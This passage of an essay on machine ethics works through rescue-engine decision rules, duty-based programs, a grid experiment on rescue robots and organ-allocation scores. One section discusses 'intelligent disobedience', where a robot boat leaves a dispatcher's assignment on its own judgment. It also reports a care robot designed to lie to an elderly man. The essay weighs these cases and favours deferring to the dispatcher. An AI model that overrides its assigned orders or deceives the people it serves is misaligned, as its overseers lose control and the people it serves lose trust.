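W(a) = Σᵢ f(pᵢ(a))

The curve f always rises, but more slowly as the person's position improves. Square roots and logarithms both have this shape, but they give different answers when applied to the chances of survival in the flood.

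| Curve | House A | House B | House C | Boat goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain total) | 1.22 | 1.92 | 1.20 | House B |
| Square root | 2.01 | 2.36 | 2.12 | House B |
| Fourth root | 2.736 | 2.886 | 2.883 | House B, barely |
| Natural logarithm | −6.83 | −6.43 | −5.40 | House C |

(The logarithms are negative because every chance is below 1, and the highest score still wins.)

Leximin would mistakenly send the boat to the ill man to raise his chance by a single percentage point. Weighting avoids this. With logarithms, the boat would go to him only if it raised his chance above 18%, and with square roots only if it raised it above 89%.

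The method needs absolute levels, as Parfit's view does. Leben's losses are negative numbers, which have no real square root or logarithm, so a programmer cannot simply add a curve to his engine. If one person in the flood were certain to die wherever the boat went, that person's zero would give every row a logarithmic score of minus infinity, and the engine could not choose between the rows. The designer would have to leave that person out of the calculation or use another curve.

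### Choosing the curve

Parfit says that the Priority View does not determine how much priority the worse-off should get, so people have to use their judgement. Asking how much more a small benefit should count for someone who is worse off can make that judgement easier. If one person's chance of survival is half another's, an extra percentage point counts about 1.4 times as much for the person with the lower chance with square roots, and twice as much with logarithms. In the flood, before any rescue, the ill man's chance is a fifteenth of a 70-year-old's, so a small improvement for him counts nearly four times as much with square roots and fifteen times as much with logarithms.

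Some people will think fifteen is too high. The logarithm also treats raising one person's chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 as equal to raising another's from 10% to certainty, because both multiply the chance by ten. That looks like a milder form of leximin's mistake.

A familiar case, which Parfit borrows from Thomas Nagel, can serve as a test. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. Moving to the city would help the handicapped child, but moving to a suburb would give the healthy child a larger benefit. Parfit adds figures to the case, though he warns that they look more precise than they are.

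| Move | Healthy child | Handicapped child | Plain total | Sum of square roots | Sum of −1/x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the city | 20 | 10 | 30 | 7.63 | −0.150 |
| To the suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 | 8.00 | −0.151 |

Nagel thinks it more urgent to help the handicapped child, although he allows that other considerations could outweigh this. With these figures, someone who would move to the city on grounds of priority alone needs a very steep curve. Square roots and logarithms both favour the suburb, and −1/x favours the city only slightly. Someone who finds the city obviously right but thinks logarithms far too steep for the flood must give up one of those judgements, or explain why a child's welfare and a chance of survival need different curves.

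Economic data cannot supply the curve, which expresses a further moral claim that the same improvement in someone's life matters more if that person is worse off. Economists can try to measure how much more an extra $100 usually does for a poor person than for a rich one. But Parfit's units are benefits rather than resources, so each unit already stands for a roughly equal improvement in someone's life.

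Harsanyi's argument from self-interest does not help much either, because it gives no reason for a curve when everyone wants only to survive the month. A designer could survey the public about a range of cases and fit a curve to the answers, which would at least let others inspect the choice. Houses B and C nearly tie with fourth roots, which suggests that designers should publish both the curve and the range of curves that would lead to the same decision, whatever method they use.

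### Chances or final results

So far, the curve has applied to chances of survival, but it isn't obvious that a low chance is itself a way of being badly off. In a month, each of the four will be either alive or dead. If priority applies to those final results, the engine should weight being alive by f(1) and being dead by f(0), and then take the average for each person:

pᵢ × f(1) + (1 − pᵢ) × f(0) = f(0) + pᵢ × [f(1) − f(0)]

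The term in square brackets is the same for everybody, so as long as f(0) is finite, the engine ranks the houses by the plain sum of the chances and sends the boat to House B, whatever the curve. Priority weighting then gives the same ranking as saving the most lives.

The choice also affects whether a lottery can improve the engine's score. If the curve applies to chances, the engine can often do better by spreading them across the houses. With logarithms, the best lottery sends the boat to House A 24% of the time, House B 37% and House C 39%. It scores −4.39, compared with −5.40 for always going to House C. Square roots also favour a lottery, but one that picks House B about three times in four. If the curve applies to final results, a lottery's score is the average of the scores of its possible destinations, weighted by their chances, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

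Applying the curve to results has its own awkward consequence, which is that the engine can choose a plan that gives everyone worse prospects. Suppose two ten-year-olds are trapped. A risky plan will save one child, who will live to 80, while the other dies now, and each is equally likely to survive. A safe plan will save both, but with injuries that mean they die at 44. The risky plan is slightly better for each child in advance, because it gives each an expected lifespan of 45 years. But if the engine adds up the square roots of the final lifespans, the risky plan scores 12.1 and the safe plan 13.3, so it chooses the safe plan.

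A defender can reply that the engine has information that one child will die at ten, even if it can't identify which one. If it could, that child would have a powerful complaint, and it seems odd for the complaint to vanish because nobody can yet name the child. This reply matches the advice in the title of a paper by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, "Decide as You Would with Full Information", which Parfit cites in *Another Defence of the Priority View*.

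The reply works less well when only one person is involved. If a single child faced an even chance of dying at ten or living to 80, the engine would still choose a certain lifespan of 44 years, though the gamble offered more years on average and affected nobody else. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised this kind of objection in 2009. In *The Priority View*, McCarthy argues that any proper definition of the view has to involve risk, and that the view fails.

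For a rescue engine, applying priority to results seems better than applying it to chances, because survivors and their families have to live with the results. But the engine's measure of results should cover more than whether someone is alive after a month. It could use the age at which each person dies, which brings back priority for those who have had the least life. In the flood, the girl would die at 8 or 83, each person in House B at 70 or 85, and the ill man at 40 or 50. The table shows how much the boat adds to the expected score at each house.

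| Curve applied to age at death | House A | House B | House C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Square root | 3.14 | 1.02 | 0.36 |
| Natural logarithm | 1.17 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The girl wins with every curve, and her lead grows as the curve gets steeper. She also wins without a curve, when the scores are just life-years totals, so priority strengthens the existing case for saving her. Priority helps the ill man much less. He is thirty years younger than the people in House B, but rescue would add so few years to his life that even with logarithms he scores slightly below either of them alone.

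## Adding duties, prohibitions and assigned tasks

All the rules so far are based on the payoff table, which records only what each action does to each person. Suppose the boat's crew had radioed the ill man in House C and promised to fetch him, and he had then turned away a neighbour with a canoe. The table would still show a 2% chance for him without the boat, the same as if nobody had promised him anything.

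The table also has no place for a dispatcher's orders or for how the crew carries out a rescue. If the crew could reach House B only by tipping a stranger out of his canoe and taking it, the engine could add a column for the stranger, but it would treat his death like the death of anyone the boat fails to reach.

Anyone who thinks the crew owed the man something, whatever the effects of breaking its promise, has to put the duty itself into the engine. Counting the broken promise as an outcome would require estimating how many more people may die in later floods because they stopped trusting rescuers, and nobody can estimate that well. If the man drowns, perhaps nobody else will ever know about the promise, so there may be no loss of trust to count. Programmers have added duties by weighing them, by writing logical rules, and by removing forbidden actions before scoring the rest.

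### Weighing duties

Jeremy, the early program mentioned at the start, has no duty except to maximise pleasure, so a broken promise counts against an action only if it upsets someone. The user rates how pleasant each result would be for each person, from −2 to 2, and how likely it is, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds the products for each action and recommends the action with the highest total. For example, a very pleasant and very likely result for one person scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

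Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, concede that such a theory could permit killing one person to save five. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross and named Jeremy's successor, W.D., after him. Ross listed seven prima facie duties, each of which binds unless a stronger one overrides it: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, justice, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. In the flood, the duty to keep promises favours House C and the duty to do good favours House B. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger, which a program cannot do.

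Anderson and colleagues found the obvious solution, giving each duty a weight and adding up the results, too crude. Two judgments that many people would share show why.

| Choice | Extra harm prevented by breaking the promise | Extra promise-keeping | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break a minor promise to prevent slight harm | +1 | −1 | Keep the promise |
| Break a serious promise to prevent severe harm | +2 | −2 | Break the promise |

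If h is the weight for preventing harm and f is the weight for keeping promises, the first judgment requires h < f and the second requires 2h > 2f, so no pair of weights satisfies both.

GenEth, a later program by Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, uses thresholds instead. It subtracts one action's score on each duty from the other's, and prefers the first action if the differences pass at least one set of minimum values. The following principle gives both judgments in the table, where Δ is the first action's score minus the second's:

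Δharm prevented ≥ 2, or (Δpromise-keeping ≥ 1 and Δharm prevented ≥ −1)

GenEth learns its thresholds from cases on which ethicists agree. Anderson and Anderson (2013) explain the method with a single duty in an earlier paper, *GENETH*. One action satisfies the duty (+1) and the other violates it (−1). The ethicist prefers the first, so the difference between their scores is 2, or −2 with the actions swapped. The program starts with a threshold of −2, which accepts both orders, and raises it to −1, which rejects the swapped one. At −1 the program would still prefer one action to another that was equally good, so it raises the threshold to 1 when given a case of that kind.

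The program also finds gaps in the ethicist's description. In a test on medication reminders, the ethicist told it to notify a supervisor if a patient refused a drug and would come to harm without it, but to respect the refusal if the drug offered only a small benefit. A third case, with a large benefit, had the same scores as the small-benefit case but the opposite answer. The program reported the contradiction, and the ethicist resolved it by widening the scale for benefit. The ethicist could widen the scale for the crew's promise in the same way, so that breaking it scores higher if the man gave up a canoe than if he lost nothing by waiting.

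To test GenEth's principles, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 questions from four fields, including search and rescue. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%. But about 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from, and one of the ethicists, whose answers all matched, worked on the project. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%.

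Anderson and Anderson also think that machines should not make decisions that ethicists disagree about. By that standard, GenEth might be able to judge how much a promise matters, but it could not choose between saving the most lives and saving the most life-years.

### Rules that permit or forbid

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes HERA, a software library for robots that gives verdicts instead of a single score. A designer lists the possible actions and their consequences, and specifies what causes what, what each consequence is worth and what the agent intends. The program then checks every action against several principles.

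One of their examples is an overloaded boat that will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea. Three equations describe the situation:

- ship sinks = not (crew throws man)
- man dies = (crew throws man) or (ship sinks)
- three others die = ship sinks

Each death counts as −1 and each survival as +1, so throwing the man overboard scores −1 + 3 = 2 and doing nothing scores −1 − 3 = −4. The other examples are the trolley problem and a care robot that gets an elderly man to exercise by falsely telling him it will end up in a junkyard if he doesn't.

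| Principle | Divert the trolley | Throw the man overboard | Lie to the elderly man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: the highest total | Required | Required | Required |
| Pareto: reject an action if another is better in some way and worse in none | Permitted | Required | Permitted |
| Double effect: harm may be a side effect but not a goal or a means | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

The lie fails the test of double effect because the man's false belief is both a harm and the means of making him healthy. Throwing the man overboard passes because, as Lindner and colleagues explain, he would drown with the ship anyway, so the act does not cause his death.

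That second verdict depends heavily on how the designer divides up the events. Suppose the model also included the man's being in the sea as a consequence and counted it as a harm. His being in the sea keeps the ship afloat, so a harm would now be the means to a good, and the principle would forbid throwing him overboard even though the situation on the ship was the same.

A robot boat could face a version of the lying case. If a man in a flooded house refuses to leave, the boat could falsely tell him that the house is on fire. HERA's utilitarian principle would probably require the lie, and the principle of double effect would forbid it. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot can pause and ask a human when its principles conflict, which is sensible if the water is rising slowly.

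HERA's variables can only be true or false, so it cannot distinguish a 2% chance of survival from none. Someone also has to build its causal model beforehand, and *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) points out that the robot cannot revise this model when circumstances change, as they constantly do in a flood. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a serious mistake in which a smart home, programmed with double effect in a re-implementation of HERA, would not evacuate during a fire.

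Logic programming is another way to write such rules. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, favour it because people can read the rules and because moral rules usually have exceptions. Two lines could cover the promise and the stolen canoe:

- go(House) ← promised(House), not cut_off(House)
- ← go(House), route_kills(House)

Under the first line, the boat must go to a house if the crew promised to, unless the house is cut off. The second line has nothing to the left of the arrow, which makes it a constraint. It rules out any solution that includes going to a house by a route that kills someone.

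The word "not" here means that the program has no basis for concluding that the statement is true. If nobody has reported that House C is cut off, the program assumes that the boat can reach it. This lets the program act on incomplete information, as rescuers must, but it may also send the boat to a house that is cut off.

Rules can also conflict. If the crew has promised to go to both House A and House C but can reach only one, a program with these rules has no solution. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, warn that a machine guided only by rules cannot decide when its rules contradict each other. Their system can return "acceptable", "unacceptable" or "undetermined". The last result avoids an unsupported verdict, but it leaves the crew without a decision about where to go.

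More often, rules leave too many options open. Going to any of the three houses is decent, so a rule based only on the nature of an act would permit all three, and the boat's program would need another criterion to choose one.

### An automated Kantian test

Kant's universal law test asks whether everyone could act on the same principle. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, wrote it in about 100 lines of code for Isabelle, a program that searches for proofs. (Isabelle here proves that an act is wrong, not that a robot's program obeys its rules.) A principle, or maxim, has the form (C, A, G): in circumstances C, do act A for goal G. The test prohibits a maxim if the following holds:

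everyone adopts (C, A, G) → doing A no longer achieves G

The test prohibits lying because if everyone lied about something, nobody would believe what was said about it, and lying would no longer deceive anyone. It permits joking because a joke doesn't need anyone to believe it.

A boat crew might act on the maxim "When a dispatcher assigns us to one person, go to a larger group instead, to save more lives." If every crew did this, several boats might turn up at House B and none at the others. More people would die, so the maxim would fail. But if dispatchers learned to send each boat to the largest group still waiting, the maxim would pass. Isabelle cannot determine which would happen. Singh had to supply a similar assumption about lying, that people stop believing a statement once everyone lies about it.

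The verdict also depends on the maxim's wording. Singh notes that a maxim of lying for easy money passes the test if it applies only to people called John Doe, because few people have that name. A rescue crew's maxim could likewise pass if it applied only to boats with a particular registration number. Singh accepts that the system needs some way to decide which circumstances are morally relevant.

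### Removing options before scoring the rest

The simplest way to combine rules with scores is to delete every action that breaks a constraint and apply the decision rule to what is left:

choose the a in Allowed with the highest S(a)

S could be any of the scores discussed so far. Under the most-lives rule, the promise to the ill man in House C would work as follows.

| How the engine treats the promise | House A | House B | House C | Boat goes to |
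|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.48 | House B |
| Adds 0.5 lives for keeping it | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.98 | House B |
| Adds 1 life for keeping it | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.48 | House C |
| Removes any action that breaks it | Removed | Removed | 0.48 | House C |

If the designer gives the promise a weight, the engine keeps it when that weight is more than 0.72 lives. If the designer makes it a filter, the engine always keeps it, even if House B holds fifty people. Few people think a promise is that binding, so a designer might let the engine break it when keeping it would mean losing more than 0.72 lives. But this exception leads to the same choice as a weight of 0.72. An absolute filter suits a prohibition better. A designer could forbid the boat to kill the canoeist under any circumstances, although even this would become hard to defend if sparing him meant that thousands of others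 died.

Several machines have worked this way. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* describes a humanoid robot, built by Vanderelst and Winfield, that predicts the results of its actions and checks them against three laws. The check only ruled out actions, and the robot's ordinary controller handled the rest. Bonnemains and colleagues describe a design by Ronald Arkin for autonomous weapons that turns the rules of war into constraints. The system can tighten these constraints in response to the results of its actions but can never loosen them.

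A filter needs a fallback for cases where it rules out every action. If the crew has promised to go to both House A and House C, every destination breaks a promise, and staying ashore breaks both. An engine with no allowed action might leave the boat at its mooring and save nobody. The designer could tell the engine to choose the action that breaks the fewest constraints, or to rank the constraints and give up the least important first.

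### Learning reasons and ranking them

A robot can learn such a ranking from correction. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a simulated robot that delivers a package across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the river and soon drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot may also push people in if it bumps into them on the bridge, so it may have to choose between reaching a drowning person quickly and waiting for someone to get out of the way.

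The robot represents its reasons as default rules, which hold unless something overrides them:

- someone is in the water → rescue them
- someone is on the bridge → do not push them off

The robot does not have to start with either rule. Suppose it ignores a drowning person and carries on with its delivery. A "moral judge", which could be a group of people with a stake in the robot's behaviour, tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue. The robot then adds the first rule to its list. If it later faces both situations at once and cannot follow both rules, the judge's feedback teaches it which takes priority.

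Separate parts of the program then carry out the obligations. A technique called shielding can block movements that would push someone off the bridge. Rescue needs a sequence of actions, so the robot learns it by trial and error. In early tests, Dargasz found that the robot learned its reasons from feedback and acted on them. But the judge in these tests was a program with fixed rules. A panel of real people might contradict itself, and the robot would then need a way to handle two opposite rankings.

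Even a consistent judge might teach the robot a bad ranking. Dargasz suggests that a robot that ranked rescue first, and pushed one person off the bridge to save another, would arguably be reasoning soundly. This is hard to accept, because the person it pushes also can't get out of the river without help, so one of the two will still drown unless the robot can pull both out in time.

A fixed ranking also ignores numbers and probabilities. If "do not push" comes first, one person on the bridge can stop the robot from saving ten in the river. If "rescue" comes first, the robot may push ten people in to reach one. Leximin has a similar flaw because it gives the worst-off absolute priority. Dargasz discusses this weakness of fixed rankings and suggests that the reasons could be ranked by expected outcomes. The robot would then use scores again, but only to resolve conflicts between obligations.

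### Five robots on a grid

An assigned task can conflict with other rescues as well as with rules. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compared five programs for a simulated rescue vehicle ordered to fetch a particular person. Each program ran on the same 1,000 random maps.

Every map was a 20 × 20 grid with five victims, five hazard zones of 4 × 4 cells and a safe haven in one corner. The vehicle had to pick up the assigned victim within 45 units of time and then deliver them to the safe haven. The other four victims had the same deadline. The vehicle could carry two people at once and could divert only to victims within five cells. Entering a hazard cell broke a rule. It also took six units of time instead of one in one version of the experiment, but no extra time in the other.

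Two of the programs never diverted. The other three considered diverting whenever they came near another victim, and compared the present state with the state after picking that person up, using this formula:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

The table gives the share of assigned victims that each program saved.

| Program | Diverts to other victims | Avoids hazards | Saved, hazards slow | Saved, hazards not slow |
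|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-only | Never | No | 0.726 | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | If U rises | No | Lowest of the five | 0.633 |
| Rule-following | Never | Yes | 0.813 | 0.811 |
| Utilitarian with rules | If U rises | Yes | Also low | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | If U rises and it can still save the assigned victim | Yes | 0.812 | 0.811 |

The task-only program's sole goal is to save its assigned victim, but when hazards slowed travel, it saved fewer assigned victims than the rule-following program did. It took the shortest route, even through hazards. A journey of 25 cells, five of them hazards, takes 20 + 30 = 50 units, which misses the deadline of 45. When hazards added no time, the program never failed, because no two cells on the grid are more than 38 moves apart.

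The rule-following program failed on about 19% of maps in both versions. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues do not break these failures down, but in most of them the vehicle probably could have reached the assigned victim in time and was not allowed to enter the hazard zone where the victim was. Five randomly placed zones would cover about 18% of the cells on average, allowing for overlaps, so if victims can appear anywhere, about 18% of assigned victims would be inside a zone.

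On a grid, this affects a random fifth of the victims. In a real flood or fire, people need rescuing because they are somewhere dangerous, so a rule against entering dangerous places could exclude nearly all of them. The rule needs to specify who is at risk and how much risk is acceptable.

The utilitarian program failed to save some assigned victims because it stopped for others on the way. When hazards slowed the vehicle, adding the hazard rule saved more assigned victims, probably because it kept the vehicle out of the slow cells. When hazards added no travel time, the rule reduced the number of assigned victims saved. If the rule puts 19% of assigned victims out of reach and diversions prevent the rescue of the same proportion of the rest as before, the expected share saved is 0.633 × 0.811 = 0.513, close to the actual 0.507.

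Those diversions resulted more from the program's failure to look far ahead than from utilitarianism. Picking up someone five moves away adds 50 points for carrying them and subtracts 5 for time, so U rises by 45. The calculation omits the 100 points lost if the assigned victim dies 20 moves later because of the detour. The program also compares the detour with the present moment, not with continuing towards the assigned victim. A utilitarian program that predicted the whole mission would have avoided many of these mistakes.

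The dutiful program predicts the consequences of its actions, but only for the assigned victim. In one illustration, its orders are to save John. It meets Sheila on the way and calculates that stopping for her would make it too late to save John, so it leaves her. After fetching John, it picks up a third victim, Max.

Keeping to the assignment also increased the total number of people saved. When hazards cost no extra time, the dutiful program rescued an average of 1.540 people per map, compared with 1.361 for the utilitarian program with rules. Per 1,000 maps, it saved 304 more assigned victims and 125 fewer others, a net gain of 179, even though it could make only one extra rescue per mission. The result is good evidence that checking a commitment can correct a short-sighted score, but weaker evidence that commitments save lives in general, since a program that planned further ahead might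 have done as well without one.

The printed rule also has a flaw. It allows a diversion only if the vehicle can still save the assigned victim afterwards, so if that person can no longer be saved, the vehicle would drive past others it could save. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say they want the program to protect commitments that remain feasible, so a programmer should turn this condition off once the assignment is no longer feasible.

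The toy grid leaves out most of what makes this choice difficult. The programs work with exact deadlines, and a victim reached a moment before the deadline counts as saved, whereas the triage robots described earlier had trouble telling whether someone was bleeding. All the victims have the same deadline, so none is more urgent than another. There is only one vehicle and no dispatcher to call. Because the vehicle holds only two people, it never has to choose between its assigned victim and a crowd.

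In the flood, the boat has time to reach only one house, so any diversion means abandoning the assignment. A dutiful engine would go wherever the dispatcher sent it. If the dispatcher chose House C, following the order would mean giving up 0.72 expected lives.

### Whether to leave the assigned task

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues draw on research into "intelligent disobedience", the idea that a machine should sometimes refuse or change an order to serve the purpose behind it. A dispatcher who sends a boat to House C to save lives may not know that two people are trapped in House B, where the crew can see them at the window. If the crew follows the order exactly, the dispatcher might regret the result.

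But the dispatcher may have information that the boat lacks, such as whether another boat is already on its way to House B. If one is, diverting there saves nobody extra and abandons the ill man, which loses 0.48 expected lives. If no other boat is coming, diverting gains 0.72. On these figures, the boat should divert only if the chance of another boat is below 60%. An engine that uses only its own payoff table will treat that chance as zero.

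Disobedience also makes planning harder. A dispatcher with two boats can send one to House A and the other to House B, for a gain of 1.70 expected lives. If each boat instead chooses the house where it can save the most people, the same correct calculation sends both to House B, and the gain is only 1.20.

One objection to machines that disobey is that they may lack the standing to do so. The philosopher Seumas Miller asks whether institutional authority, as distinct from causal control, can apply to robots. If it cannot, he argues, robots cannot hold institutional roles in any deep sense. A human coxswain who ignores an order knows that she is disobeying and can explain herself afterwards, whereas a robot boat that diverts is following another instruction, which its designers wrote. The dispute is then between the designers and the dispatcher, and only the dispatcher knows about this particular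 flood.

Deferring seems the better default when the boat can contact a dispatcher. A call takes seconds, and asking whether anyone is going to the two people at House B would settle most of the uncertainty. It is reasonable to add the dutiful program's policy of accepting extra rescues that leave the assignment intact, since the assigned person loses almost nothing.

A boat with no radio contact is a harder case. If it always follows its assignment, it may pass a roof with twenty people on it to reach a man who has already died. The rescue service could instead agree beforehand on how many more expected lives a diversion must save before a boat may leave its assignment, and tell dispatchers the figure so they can plan for it. For a boat assigned to House C, a threshold of half an expected life would send it to House B, and a threshold of one would keep it on course.

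## Combining disputed principles in one score: ventilators and organs

A boat that may leave its assignment only to save an extra half a life is trading a duty against lives at a fixed rate. Hospitals and transplant services make similar trades routinely, because they have to rank patients while people still disagree about whether to put the sickest, the youngest or those with most to gain first. Some of them use a composite score, one number made by weighting and adding several criteria. The designer chooses the criteria, puts them on a common scale, sets a weight for each and adds:

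S(a) = w₁c₁(a) + w₂c₂(a) + …

Here c₁(a) is how well action a does on the first criterion and w₁ is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1. People who cannot agree on a single principle can sometimes agree on weights, which is much of the method's appeal.

### The scale matters as much as the weights

Suppose the flood engine scores houses on the life-years the boat would add and on urgency, measured as one minus a person's chance of survival if left. Life-years run into the tens and urgency cannot exceed 1, so the designer has to convert at least one of them to make their scales comparable. One method divides each house's life-years by the largest total. Another rescales both criteria so that, on each, the house with the lowest value scores 0 and the house with the highest scores 1.

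| House | Life-years as a share of the largest | Urgency | Life-years, stretched | Urgency, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (girl of 8) | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.71 |
| B (two people of 70) | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |
| C (ill man of 40) | 0.128 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |

Let w be the weight on life-years. With the first method, House A scores 0.90 + 0.10w and House C scores 0.98 − 0.852w, so the boat goes to the ill man only if w is below about 8%. With the second, the scores are 0.714 + 0.286w and 1 − w, and it goes to him if w is below about 22%. A committee that gave life-years a weight of 15% would therefore send the boat to the girl under the first method and to the ill man under the second, with the same weights and the same predictions.

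The two thresholds differ because the first method leaves the urgency figures close together. The highest and lowest urgency figures differ by 0.28, compared with 0.872 for life-years, so life-years affect the total about three times as much as their stated weight suggests.

Stretching corrects this but makes the result depend on who else needs rescuing. Suppose a neighbour with a canoe reaches House B first. The girl now has the lower urgency of the two people left, so her stretched urgency falls from 0.71 to 0, and the threshold rises from 22% to 50%. If life-years had a weight of 30%, the boat would go to the girl while House B was waiting but to the ill man once the canoe had reached House B, even though House B would not have got the boat in either case.

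A fixed scale avoids that problem because the designer decides in advance how many life-years are worth one point of urgency, regardless of who is in the water. That trade-off is the moral question, and designers who use either of the other two methods settle it unintentionally.

House B cannot win on either scale, whatever the weights, because House A beats it on both criteria. House B can win only if the designer adds a third criterion, such as the number of lives saved. If lives are scored as a share of the largest total and the remaining weight is split equally between life-years and urgency, the boat goes to House B once lives have more than about 38% of the weight.

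### Lungs in the United States

American hospitals have ranked lung patients with a composite score since March 2023. Under the previous system, a donor lung went first to the highest-scoring compatible patient within 250 nautical miles. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022), in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, point out that a patient 248 miles away would come before a higher-scoring patient at 252 miles. The new score replaces the 250-mile cutoff with points for distance.

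The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the criteria and both sets of weights.

| Criterion | Who gets more points | Weight from 2023 | Present weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | People likely to die within a year without a transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
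| Survival after transplant | People likely to live longer in the five years afterwards | 25% | 23.6% |
| Blood type, antibodies and height | People with few compatible donors | 15% | 14.2% |
| Age | Anyone under 18 | 20% | 18.9% |
| Past donation | Living organ donors | 5% | 4.7% |
| Placement efficiency | People close to the donor hospital | 10% | 15% |

To choose the original weights, the network first asked people involved in lung transplantation to compare the criteria, and used their answers to set the weights for biology and patient access (age and past donation). Its lung committee then wanted to see the effects of different weights for urgency, survival after transplant and distance. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues simulated six combinations, using patients who were on the list in 2018 and 2019. The table shows deaths on the waiting list over those two years, compared with 435 under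 the old system.

| Urgency compared with later survival | Distance 10% | Distance 15% | Distance 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 260 | 269 | 280 |
| Urgency counts double | 231 | 236 | 247 |

The network adopted the equal weights with distance at 10%. In the simulation, this combination led to 29 more deaths on the waiting list than the combination with the fewest, but more transplants went to the patients with the longest predicted survival. The simulation could follow recipients for only two years, and survival over that period was similar under every combination, so it could not show whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

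Equal weights also do not give the two kinds of survival equal influence. The score measures urgency, or waiting-list survival, over 365 days and survival after transplant over 1,826. Valapour, Masotti and colleagues show in the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* that more than half of the people on the list at the end of 2024 had predicted survival after transplant of 1,360 to 1,485 days, a range of 125 days. If points rose in a straight line with days, a 125-day difference in survival after transplant would be worth 1.7 points under the 2023 weights, while the same difference in waiting-list survival would be worth 8.6.

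This may help to explain a result that Valapour, Masotti and colleagues found surprising. Patients with the longest predicted survival after a transplant made up 20% of the waiting list and 23.5% of recipients, while those with the shortest made up about 27% of both. The two criteria also conflict, since the patients with the shortest predicted survival died on the waiting list almost three times as often as those with the longest.

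The early results were good. HRSA's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* reports that transplants rose from 281 per 100 patient-years of waiting before the new score to 327 in its first year, while removals for death or severe illness fell from 24 to 17. HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* found no change in six-month survival after a transplant. The supply of donors grew over the same period, so the score probably explains only part of the improvement. Among the sickest patients, deaths fell from 214 per 100 patient-years in 2015 to 136 in 2024, but some of that fall must have come before the score was introduced.

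### A change of five percentage points

In October 2025, HRSA reported that hospitals and organ agencies were increasingly giving lungs to someone other than the next person in the ranking, and that the rise correlated with the new score. The network's board voted that November to raise the weight on distance from 10% to 15% and reduce the other weights proportionally. The change took effect in May 2026 under an emergency procedure, with public comment open until 3 July.

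Adding five points to distance raises its weight from 10 to 15 and cuts the total for the other criteria from 90 to 85. A distant patient now needs about 59% more of an advantage on the other criteria to make up for the same percentage shortfall in distance points. Suppose a nearby patient has 26 of the old 90 points and 80% of the distance points, while a distant patient has 30 of the old 90 and 40% of the distance points. Under the old weights, they tied at 34. Under the new weights, the nearby patient wins by 36.6 to 34.3.

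The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, notes that the lung committee had voted unanimously against changing the points. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation objected that the board lacked rigorous evidence for either the problem or the remedy. In the 2022 simulation, raising the weight of distance from 10% to 15% of the score added nine deaths over two years, although the simulation took the extra weight only from urgency and survival after transplant. HRSA expects the change to shorten journeys and improve compliance, but says it will not completely stop out-of-order placement.

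It is also unclear how far lungs were travelling. According to the annual report, more than half of transplants now involve distances of at least 500 miles, up from under 15%. *Impact of the Composite Allocation Score*, a study of 6,398 transplants, gives a typical distance of 202 miles before the change and 231 after. These figures are hard to reconcile, and a designer would want to know which is right before giving distance more weight.

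### Livers in the United Kingdom

Britain's liver scheme uses no weights for urgency and later survival. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes its aims, which are to gain more life-years from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. Since March 2018, the service has offered most livers from brain-dead donors to the adult with the highest Transplant Benefit Score:

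score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

The calculation uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient, according to *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues. Both halves of the calculation are in days, so the designers could subtract one from the other without deciding how much each should count. But the designers counted only the first five years, because they had little data beyond that.

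| Patient | Years left without a transplant | Years left with one | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 | 33 | 30 | 2 |
| Aged 65 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 4 |

The younger patient gains more than twice as much life and gets half the score.

Researchers found the same pattern when they modelled the score for 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh. Patients aged 60 and over had a median score of 1,317 days, against 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although their livers were equally diseased by standard measures. Predicted survival with a transplant was almost the same, at 1,599 and 1,573 days. Nearly all the difference came from predicted survival without one, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. Some older patients could score high enough for a liver while still too well to meet the usual criteria for joining the list, but many younger patients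 had to become dangerously ill to reach such a score.

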